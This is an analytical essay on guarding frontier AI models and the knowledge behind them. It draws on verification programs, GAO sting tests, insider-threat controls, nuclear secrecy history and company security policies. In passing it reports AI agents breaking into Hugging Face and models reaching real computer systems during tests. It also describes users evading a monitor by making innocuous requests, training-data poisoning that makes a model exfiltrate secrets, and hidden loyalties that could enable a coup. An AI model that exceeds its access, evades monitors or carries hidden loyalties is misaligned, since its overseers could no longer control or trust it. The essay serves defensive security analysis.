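Individuals must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and an outside company, Persona, holds the images. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the second tier, it must also provide evidence of what it does. A testing firm could provide an accreditation, for example, while an in-house team could name its leader and confirm that the owner of each system authorises each test. The US government helps review every application for the top tier.

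The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning an organisation down. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Checking an applicant's identity can't establish how she will use the model, so Anthropic also monitors use. It requires customers to let it keep prompts and answers, for 30 days by default, and to let people review what its automatic checks flag. Some customers with an older exemption can avoid this. Honest companies have good reason to want an exemption, because their prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet, which makes the stored records worth stealing. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records themselves while its software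 still checks them.

Keeping conversations for thirty days leaves enough time for automatic checks but little for an investigation. If an investigator first hears of a suspicious customer after six months, the early conversations may be gone unless something flagged them at the time.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A rifle seller has no comparable way to disable rifles after the sale, though Anthropic can't take back answers a customer has already received.

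Short-lived logins limit the damage from stolen credentials. Defense Access has allowed keys (strings of characters that let a program use the model) if they expire within seven days. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, enough time for about 160 exploits at 31 minutes each. Anthropic will stop allowing these keys in Defense Access on 15 December 2026 and already requires customers in the higher tiers to turn them off.

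### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used his credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most of the story comes from one unnamed person, but Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

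Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. A guessed address should have been useless, because a server can check whether each account has permission to use each model. If the reports are right, either that check was missing or the contractor's account had wider permission than the job required.

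Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The company's statement confirmed an investigation but not every detail of Bloomberg's account. Whether the activity reached Anthropic's own systems affects what needs repair, but it matters less for judging the danger, because the people in the forum could use the model either way.

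According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites, reportedly to avoid notice. A monitor that looks only for dangerous questions would have missed the group, but checking who was connecting, from which device and for which project would have been more likely to catch it.

David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. If 200 organisations each filled the 25 places that the top tier now allows, 5,000 people could use the model. If one in 1,000 of them would lend a login to a friend, we should expect five such people, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. The forum's success is weak evidence for Lindner's other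 conclusion, that China must have got in already. He may be right, but the forum had a member on a contractor's staff, and a foreign government may not have found one.

### What undercover buyers could obtain

Sellers of physical weapons and dangerous materials have dealt with impostors for much longer than AI developers have. GAO has several times sent investigators under false names to see what they could buy.

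In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigators had invented two companies and applied for licences to own devices containing radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent one company a licence within 28 days without ever visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them a total of 45 gauges used in construction. GAO withdrew the other company's application, to the state of Maryland, after officials said they would inspect the premises.

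For a 2016 report, GAO applied for licences using three more invented companies. Officials visited the companies' empty premises and refused two of them, but gave the third a licence. The investigators then altered a copy of the licence and used it to get a second supplier to agree to a sale. Together, the two orders would have given them enough material to reach a more dangerous category than the licence allowed.

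For a 2022 report, GAO investigators forged a licence. Two suppliers accepted it, took payment and shipped the material, but GAO refused delivery and the material was returned safely. Each order was small enough that the rules didn't require the supplier to check the licence with the issuing authority. A buyer who combined several such orders could have passed the threshold for that check without anyone noticing.

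The Pentagon did no better in 2017, when GAO invented a federal law enforcement agency and applied in its name to a programme that gives away surplus military equipment. The programme's staff dealt with the fake agency by email and never phoned or visited it. They gave it more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and training versions of rifles and pipe bombs that could have been made lethal with parts from ordinary shops.

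Two of the five licence applications succeeded. Officials had visited, or said they would visit, all three companies that failed, but they had also visited one of the two that succeeded. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that someone with a website and a rented office could get a licence, and that a visit helps only if the official is prepared to refuse one.

### Checking with the issuer

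The forged licence exposed a weakness that suppliers can't fix by reading licences more carefully. If each supplier had an 80 per cent chance of spotting a forgery (an invented figure), an impostor who tried ten suppliers would have an 89 per cent chance of fooling at least one. If every supplier instead asks the issuer whether the licence is real and what it permits, the quality of the forgery no longer matters.

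American rules already required suppliers to check licences with the issuer for larger quantities, and GAO recommended extending the requirement to smaller ones. The supplier has to find the issuer's telephone number or database independently, because a forger can print a false number on the licence. Such checks would have exposed the altered licences in the earlier tests, but not the genuine licences that officials had issued to invented companies.

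Anthropic applies part of this lesson. It asks applicants for links to public registries, certification directories or the issuer's own page, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. However, it relies on organisations to attest to their own security controls, which for the higher tiers include background checks and control over the devices staff use. Anthropic could start inspecting these controls by visiting a random sample of the organisations in its two higher tiers, which have few enough members to make this practical.

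Even a thorough check on the organisation doesn't establish who is actually using its access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consider this problem for the outside specialists who test models. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They single out stolen credentials, and access that stays active after the work is over, as two risks that make all the others worse.

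Their remedies include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, screening of the evaluator's staff, records of each session and a checklist for ending access. They would also assess an evaluator's security before it gets access. They make the developer responsible for most technical measures, and both parties responsible for most procedures and contract terms. This division is sensible, since a developer can close an account but may not know that the person using it has changed jobs.

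A contractor is in the same position as the licensing authority, because only the contractor can confirm that a named person still works there and needs the model for a current project. A developer could ask for this confirmation every week, or tie logins to the contractor's staff directory so that a person's login stops working when they leave.

This wouldn't have been enough in the Mythos case, because the forum member apparently did work for the contractor, so the contractor could truthfully have confirmed it. A hardware key stops a stranger who has stolen a password, but not an employee who wants to share access. The developer can make sharing harder by accepting connections only from computers the contractor controls, and can limit each account to the models its project needs.

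Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, also give what they call indicative ratings of how much each type of access adds to each risk. For someone who can only ask the model questions, they rate the danger of bypassed safeguards as high and the danger of real-world harm as medium. The second rating looks too low for a model running without safeguards, because its users have nothing to bypass. Outside evaluators work with such models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that cyber evaluations, including some built by an outside partner, normally run without the safeguards of the released models.

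Many customers don't need direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has such access. Its alternative is a tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a specific result, such as a list of patches. The customer can't ask such a tool for an exploit. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the provider has to check that customers own the code they submit. That check does little to protect open-source software, because anybody can obtain the code.

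### Misuse by staff

Developers' employees can access models that customers never see. Besides the versions without safeguards, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds, including models deliberately trained to misbehave and models trained on hazardous data to find out how dangerous they could become. Some of these models may never get a full risk evaluation because nobody plans to release them. A company therefore needs a list of them before it can decide who may use each one.

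General permission to work on the company's models shouldn't include permission to use one without safeguards. A researcher could apply separately for each project, stating the model, the subject and an end date. Someone outside the project should decide whether to approve the request, since a team leader with a deadline has a reason to approve it. A researcher testing how a model handles computer viruses doesn't need its help with biological viruses, so the system can keep its filter on biology in place.

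The company also needs a record that the user can't alter. Joshua Schulte deleted log files to hide his theft from the CIA. One defence is to link the entries:

$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$

Here $e_i$ is the latest entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of everything before it, and $H$ is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the newest fingerprint to an outside organisation, perhaps every hour. The administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. The outside organisation learns nothing about the conversations, because nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the text.

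Linking log entries doesn't help if a conversation is never logged. The server that runs the model should therefore write each entry before it sends the answer, and no setting should let a user turn this off.

A company that keeps transcripts can search them for misuse by staff long after the event, provided that the suspect doesn't run the search. Anthropic did a similar search in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests. It searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. A smaller search in July had missed an incident from January.

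### Limits on executives

Ordinary controls work poorly against the people who can change them. A chief executive can appoint the person who approves requests, and dismiss that person for refusing one. Even a mid-level manager can do a lot of damage. Trenchant asked one, Peter Williams, to investigate a leak that he had caused himself.

The approver for an executive's request should report to somebody the executive can't dismiss, such as a board committee or an outside auditor. The system should alert that committee or auditor whenever any account, without exception, replaces an approver, turns off logging or creates a new safeguards-off model. Permissive action links on nuclear weapons follow a similar principle, since an officer who has custody of a weapon doesn't have the code to unlock it.

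A board may have less power in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within a week. This showed how hard it can be to overrule a popular chief executive, though the dispute wasn't about misuse of a model. A technical lock that needs a second organisation's key would be harder to reverse that quickly than a board's decision.

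### Could a few insiders seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that obstacle, and they describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or government then adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

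For the argument to hold, AI has to surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, one group has to get well ahead of everybody else, the systems have to obey that group, and the group has to turn its advantage into physical control. If each of these assumptions had a 50 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent. They aren't independent, because very capable AI would also make a long lead and control of physical force more likely. The calculation mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

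Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they weren't replying to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. On their view, rivals and institutions would have time to react. For some time, a would-be dictator would also need people to run power stations and data centres, and those workers could stop work.

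These objections are weaker against a hidden loyalty than against the other two routes, because a hidden loyalty could spread through slow, ordinary adoption as long as the buyer fails to find it. The defence is to let several independent teams examine a model and its training records before an army or ministry relies on it.

### How secrecy can make this worse

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 makes theft of the weights less likely, but it also removes 180 potential witnesses to misuse. If each person who sees a leader misusing a model has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is more than 99.99 per cent with 200 witnesses and about 64 per cent with 20.

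| People who would see the misuse | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 200 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% |

Compartmentation, which lets staff see only what their own job requires, also makes misuse harder to notice, because someone who knows one part of a project may not realise that anything is wrong. If the company also hides the model's existence, outsiders can't ask what it is being used for.

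Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has exclusive use. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that attempts to stop AI from spreading can concentrate power. Restricted release helps because more than 200 organisations with Mythos could see what it could do. But Anthropic had used an early version internally for six weeks before the announcement. The US government helps choose who gets the top tier, which is a check on Anthropic but also gives influence to a head of state, one of the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

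A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still let an auditor check how the model is used. The auditor can see how many sessions were run with safeguards off, who approved them and how much computing power they used, without access to the weights or even the text of most conversations. Staff also need a protected way to report misuse to someone outside the company, and confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow this.

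## Can dangerous knowledge be guarded once people know it?

A company can cancel a departing engineer's login, but she still remembers how its models work. Suppose 50 people know a new training method and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year (both figures are invented). After three years, about 19 will have left. In California, where many AI companies are based, employers can't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

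Knowledge also spreads among people who stay. A training method may exist in code, notes, a slide for executives and its inventors' memories, and a thief may need only one of these. A limit on outgoing data would delay the theft of a 2-terabyte file for months, but it would not stop someone from explaining a short idea over the phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone could have leaked the mechanism in a conversation at a party.

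Many of these secrets need to be kept only for a short time, unlike knowledge of how to make a weapon, which doesn't go out of date in the same way. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A technique that halves it once is therefore worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress, and competitors may well find it on their own.

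### RAND's 44 routes

For their study, published by RAND in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They list 44 routes by which someone could steal an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six:

- drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
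- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it, as prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of doing at OpenAI
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

The experts rated approaches that target people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. In the earlier study of model weights, bribery and extortion received the lowest possible score for the two weakest classes. The difference makes sense because an amateur is unlikely to persuade an engineer to copy terabytes of data but may well get her to talk about her work.

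The main defence is compartmentation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their five levels of it with the example of a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on that data.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | What an attacker gains by taking over the researcher's account or systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It doesn't | The full recipe |
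| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her team's work and a summary of the recipe's behaviour |
| 3 | Compartments have codewords, access lists and monitored transfers | Her team's work and a summary with the techniques removed |
| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and each copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but the mark shows whose copy leaked |
| 5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | The same, and every other compartment needs a separate operation |

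Suppose a spy agency has an independent 10 per cent chance of recruiting someone in each of five teams. If every team knows the whole recipe, the agency has a 41 per cent chance of getting it. If each team knows only one of five essential parts, the chance of getting all five is one in 100,000, though the agency still has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one. Splitting up knowledge this way only works if it can be usefully divided, which a one-sentence idea cannot be.

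AI assistants can also undo the division between projects. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's software may suggest lines of code from a project that the user isn't allowed to open. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban assistants that run on outside servers, but an assistant on the company's own machines still needs the same access limits as the person using it.

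The top two levels would change how researchers live as well as how they work. At level 4, they could work remotely only from approved fixed places. They would have to report certain relationships, let the company review what they publish, and take holidays so that whoever covers for them might notice something odd. Level 5 would ban remote work on the secrets, restrict travel and possibly require staff to live on site. Only people cleared by one government would have access, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies employ. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments couldn't work in any others, even though new ideas often come from combining fields.

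### How much the experts' ratings can support

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the experts gave yes-or-no answers about each route, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score would then mean that most of the panel thought a route feasible, not that the route usually works. Elsewhere they say the experts rated each route from 1 to 5, which is a different task. They refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentation, so readers can't check there how divided the panel was.

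The panel was also small, with only 20 people. If three quarters of all suitable experts thought a route feasible, a random panel of that size would usually include between 11 and 18 who did. This panel wasn't random, either. It had four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one specialist in AI research, so few members could judge from experience how much the measures would burden researchers.

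Professional background seems to have affected the experts' answers. Some from ordinary computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence services thought them essential against a state. The two groups may have been picturing different attackers. They disagreed less about productivity than it first seemed, since both supporters and critics of strong measures accepted that these would improve security and reduce productivity. That agreement would not by itself settle whether protecting a given secret justified the lost productivity.

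### Compartmentation in the Manhattan Project

The American project to build the first atomic bombs was a very large test of whether people who know dangerous things can keep them secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know everything the job required and nothing else. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The news of Hiroshima astonished the German physicists whom the Allies were holding in England.

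The Soviet Union was much better informed. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, write that it learned of the West's research as early as September 1941. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, also passed on information about the bomb. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check one report against the other. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison, but Hall was never charged.

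Groves's rule was weakest at Los Alamos. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular talks where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory, because he thought this would help solve them faster. Stricter compartments would have limited what the two spies could report. But both men worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, and no rule could have hidden it from the people developing it.

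People on the project disagreed about how much the rule slowed the work. Groves thought it made the project more efficient by keeping people's minds on their own jobs. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, complained that it had held the work back by keeping related facts apart. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that a team doing calculations on punched-card machines solved three problems in the nine months before its members were told what the numbers were for, and nine in the three months afterwards. The explanation can't account for all of this ninefold increase in speed, because Feynman had also taken charge of the team and its members had found better ways to organise the work.

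Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were handling enriched uranium in ways that might have started an accidental chain reaction, because secrecy had kept the relevant physics from them. An AI company could make the same mistake if it hid a model's dangerous abilities from the engineers who have to contain it.

The evidence supports Szilard better on particular tasks than on the project as a whole. Nobody can know how fast the work would have gone with open laboratories, and it still produced a bomb three years after the army set up an organisation for it.

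### The hydrogen bomb article

Compartmentation limits what insiders can tell, but outsiders can sometimes work out a secret for themselves. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had never held a security clearance. He had read unclassified material and interviewed people who knew the subject. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about weapon design can be what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

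In March a federal judge banned publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. People then found similar information in a public library at Los Alamos, in reports that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeal court decided whether the ban was lawful.

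By suing, the government also showed readers that Morland was on the right track. If it had stayed silent, foreign scientists would have had only one more unverified theory. Officials who object to a passage confirm that it is worth reading, and they can't explain why it is dangerous without making it more dangerous.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a hydrogen bomb also requires an atomic bomb to set it off, and materials and factories that few states have. Publishing a working computer exploit is riskier because readers can use it the same day.

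In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory tested whether physicists could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified material. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, it recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design but not to build it. They produced one within about three years, and weapons specialists judged that it would probably have worked.

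### Skills that nobody writes down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words or diagrams. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example. If the designers stopped work and died without training successors, much of their skill would be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

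Their best evidence is the Soviet bomb. Soviet designers had Fuchs's description, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and they set out to copy the American device. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes an American example. When the United States opened Livermore as its second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952, the designers there had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. Their first two tests still failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis also reports that training a good astrophysicist to design weapons takes about ten years, and that the country had only about 50 people with that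 level of skill even at the height of the Cold War.

Both examples have other explanations. The Soviets had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, which might have taken four years even if Fuchs had sent them all the practical know-how. Livermore's designers wanted to do something new, so their failures are better evidence about invention than about copying. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis draws the more cautious conclusion that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often, costs more and takes longer, but doesn't stop. The delay gives other governments time to notice and act.

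A leaked document is therefore not a weapon, but documents still need careful handling because they can save an adversary work. Historians often estimate that Fuchs's papers saved the Soviets a year or two, rather than four.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Equipment can reduce the need for skilled people. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now a laboratory can buy a machine and train someone to use it. AI could have a similar effect by answering questions a beginner would otherwise ask an experienced colleague.

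A small improvement at each step could matter a lot. If a project has ten steps and a beginner has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right the first time is 2.8 per cent. If advice from a model raises the figure to 80 per cent per step, the chance is 10.7 per cent. But beginners can repeat a failed step, so in practice the advice would mostly save time and materials, which would shorten the delay Dennis relies on.

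AI has learned mainly from what people have written down, photographed or recorded, which by definition leaves out tacit knowledge. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't feel that a mixture is too thick. Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the people the model helped with protocols could carry them out in a lab.

Tacit skill probably protects knowledge about AI less than it protects other dangerous knowledge. Much of the skill needed to use a stolen training method is in writing and repairing software, which AI systems already do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model that anyone can download. A thief with such a method doesn't need a reactor or a laboratory. For methods used to train a large model from scratch,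 the shortage of chips still protects the secret better than the shortage of skill.

### Dangerous test questions

Evaluators can avoid writing some hazardous questions by asking about closely related knowledge instead. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test from 2024, contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones, and its designers removed sensitive items before releasing it. A model that does well probably knows some of the dangerous material too, though a high score doesn't prove it.

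More realistic questions have to stay private. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise in a virus laboratory, which makes it partly a test of tacit knowledge, and its questions are shared selectively. This also keeps them out of training data, from which a model might memorise the answers and get a misleadingly high score.

A company should guard a model's test answers at least as closely as the questions. If a model without safeguards answers an expert's question correctly, the transcript contains information that the question did not. The testers can keep transcripts in a separate store, mark each evaluator's copy and delete the text once they have recorded the score. However, this makes the score harder to check later, so an outside reviewer should look at a sample before the text is deleted.

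Nuclear questions are a special case because of the law used against *The Progressive*. A company's staff can't write a realistic answer key without handling secrets that few of them are cleared to see. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models itself in a classified setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter to tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as homework about reactors. The agency supplied a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic tested the filter on invented conversations, so it didn't have to hand over customers' chats.

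Anthropic said the filter was right 96 per cent of the time in early tests. Outsiders can't repeat the government's tests of the models, which may be unavoidable for this subject. The public therefore has to trust two organisations that both want the project to look successful.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI began its investigation after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

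The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking its internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. This proves little, because people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared them.

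OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't specify it. It said it generally keeps employment matters private.

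The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The researchers' open letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the letter also denies that they were the source of the September article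 and says they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule while doing what he thinks is his job, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. The public can't judge how true each account is without knowing which documents were involved and how OpenAI has treated similar cases.

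The dispute began before these dismissals. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). An internal hotline helps an engineer whose manager ignores her, but it is much less useful if her complaint is about the company's leaders.

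A model's design is hard to cover with any secrecy rule, because it is both a valuable secret and a possible source of danger. But outsiders don't always need to see the design to understand a warning about it. For example, a warning that a model's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's would reveal much less to a competitor than a diagram would. RAND recommends removing the techniques from summaries passed between compartments, and the same could be done for warnings.

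The US government did something similar in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. Dennis notes that it contained much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb, whose chemistry and machining were among the real secrets. Scientists could then publicly discuss anything in the report. An AI company could likewise publish a list of what staff may always disclose, such as test results showing that a safeguard has failed.

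Someone still has to decide what to remove, and a company has an interest in removing information that embarrasses it. The Wall Street Journal reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a later pilot project. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it tells its own employees not to share certain kinds of information with them, including model architectures. If a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor, METR may have to find that out from the model's behaviour.

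## Who sets the standard, who tests it, and is it worth the cost?

METR can examine only what OpenAI and Anthropic agree to show it. An inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is in a stronger position, because the commission licenses nuclear plants, decides which attackers they must be able to defeat and can shut a plant down.

AI developers mostly write their own safety policies, choose which thieves to plan for and judge whether they have done enough. In 2003, nuclear companies lobbied over the official description of the attackers they had to plan for, but the regulator made the final decision, and congressional auditors could examine how it did so.

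### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the clearest list of attackers. Its ASL-3 protections, which the company activated eight days after that version took effect, are meant to guard against criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and states that attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic.

The same version excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore didn't promise to stop the employees best placed to copy the weights, although it does require two people to approve access to them.

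Anthropic's first reason was that it mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing the public model's safeguards than through theft. Its second was that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The first reason is plausible, but the second holds only if the thief keeps the weights private. If one employee posts them online, anyone can get a copy, and Anthropic can't recall the weights the way it can block a trick.

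Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and doesn't withdraw the exclusion. It also recommends that by the time AI can automate the work of AI researchers, the whole industry should have security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls that stop even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because a company that slowed down might let less careful rivals set the pace.

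There may not be much time. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate such work as soon as early 2027. It aims to broadly improve its security by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to that goal, because it is building more of its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and during development if a model's capabilities reach "Critical". The 2025 version lists types of security control, including outside audits, but doesn't say how capable an attacker the controls must stop. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, asked the company to name the attackers it does and doesn't plan for. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

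| Company and policy | Attackers it promises to stop | Attackers it excludes | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most attackers, including terrorists and ordinary employees | Insiders with access to systems that process the weights; states that target it specifically | Its executives; outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No grade given | None named | Its executives, overseen by a board committee |
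| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties | Organised criminals and insiders, because SL2 doesn't cover them | The company |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general, as far as is feasible and commercially practical | None named | The company |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated attacker who isn't a state | States, by implication | The company |

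The table covers only what companies promised in their 2025 policies, which may have changed since. A company may also be better protected than its policy requires. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 in practice, while Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 was that most were finishing SL2. Both could be right, since the companies had about a year to improve between them. But SL3 should include some defence against insiders, so a company whose defences don't cover its most trusted engineers has only partly met the standard.

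Google DeepMind's policy recommends security levels up to SL4 for models that could speed up AI research, but SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. Nevo criticises the choice of SL2. If the main concern is terrorism, this order is odd, because the models a rival developer would want get the stronger protection. It makes more sense if the company expects terrorists to misuse the public service instead of stealing the weights.

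### What the law requires

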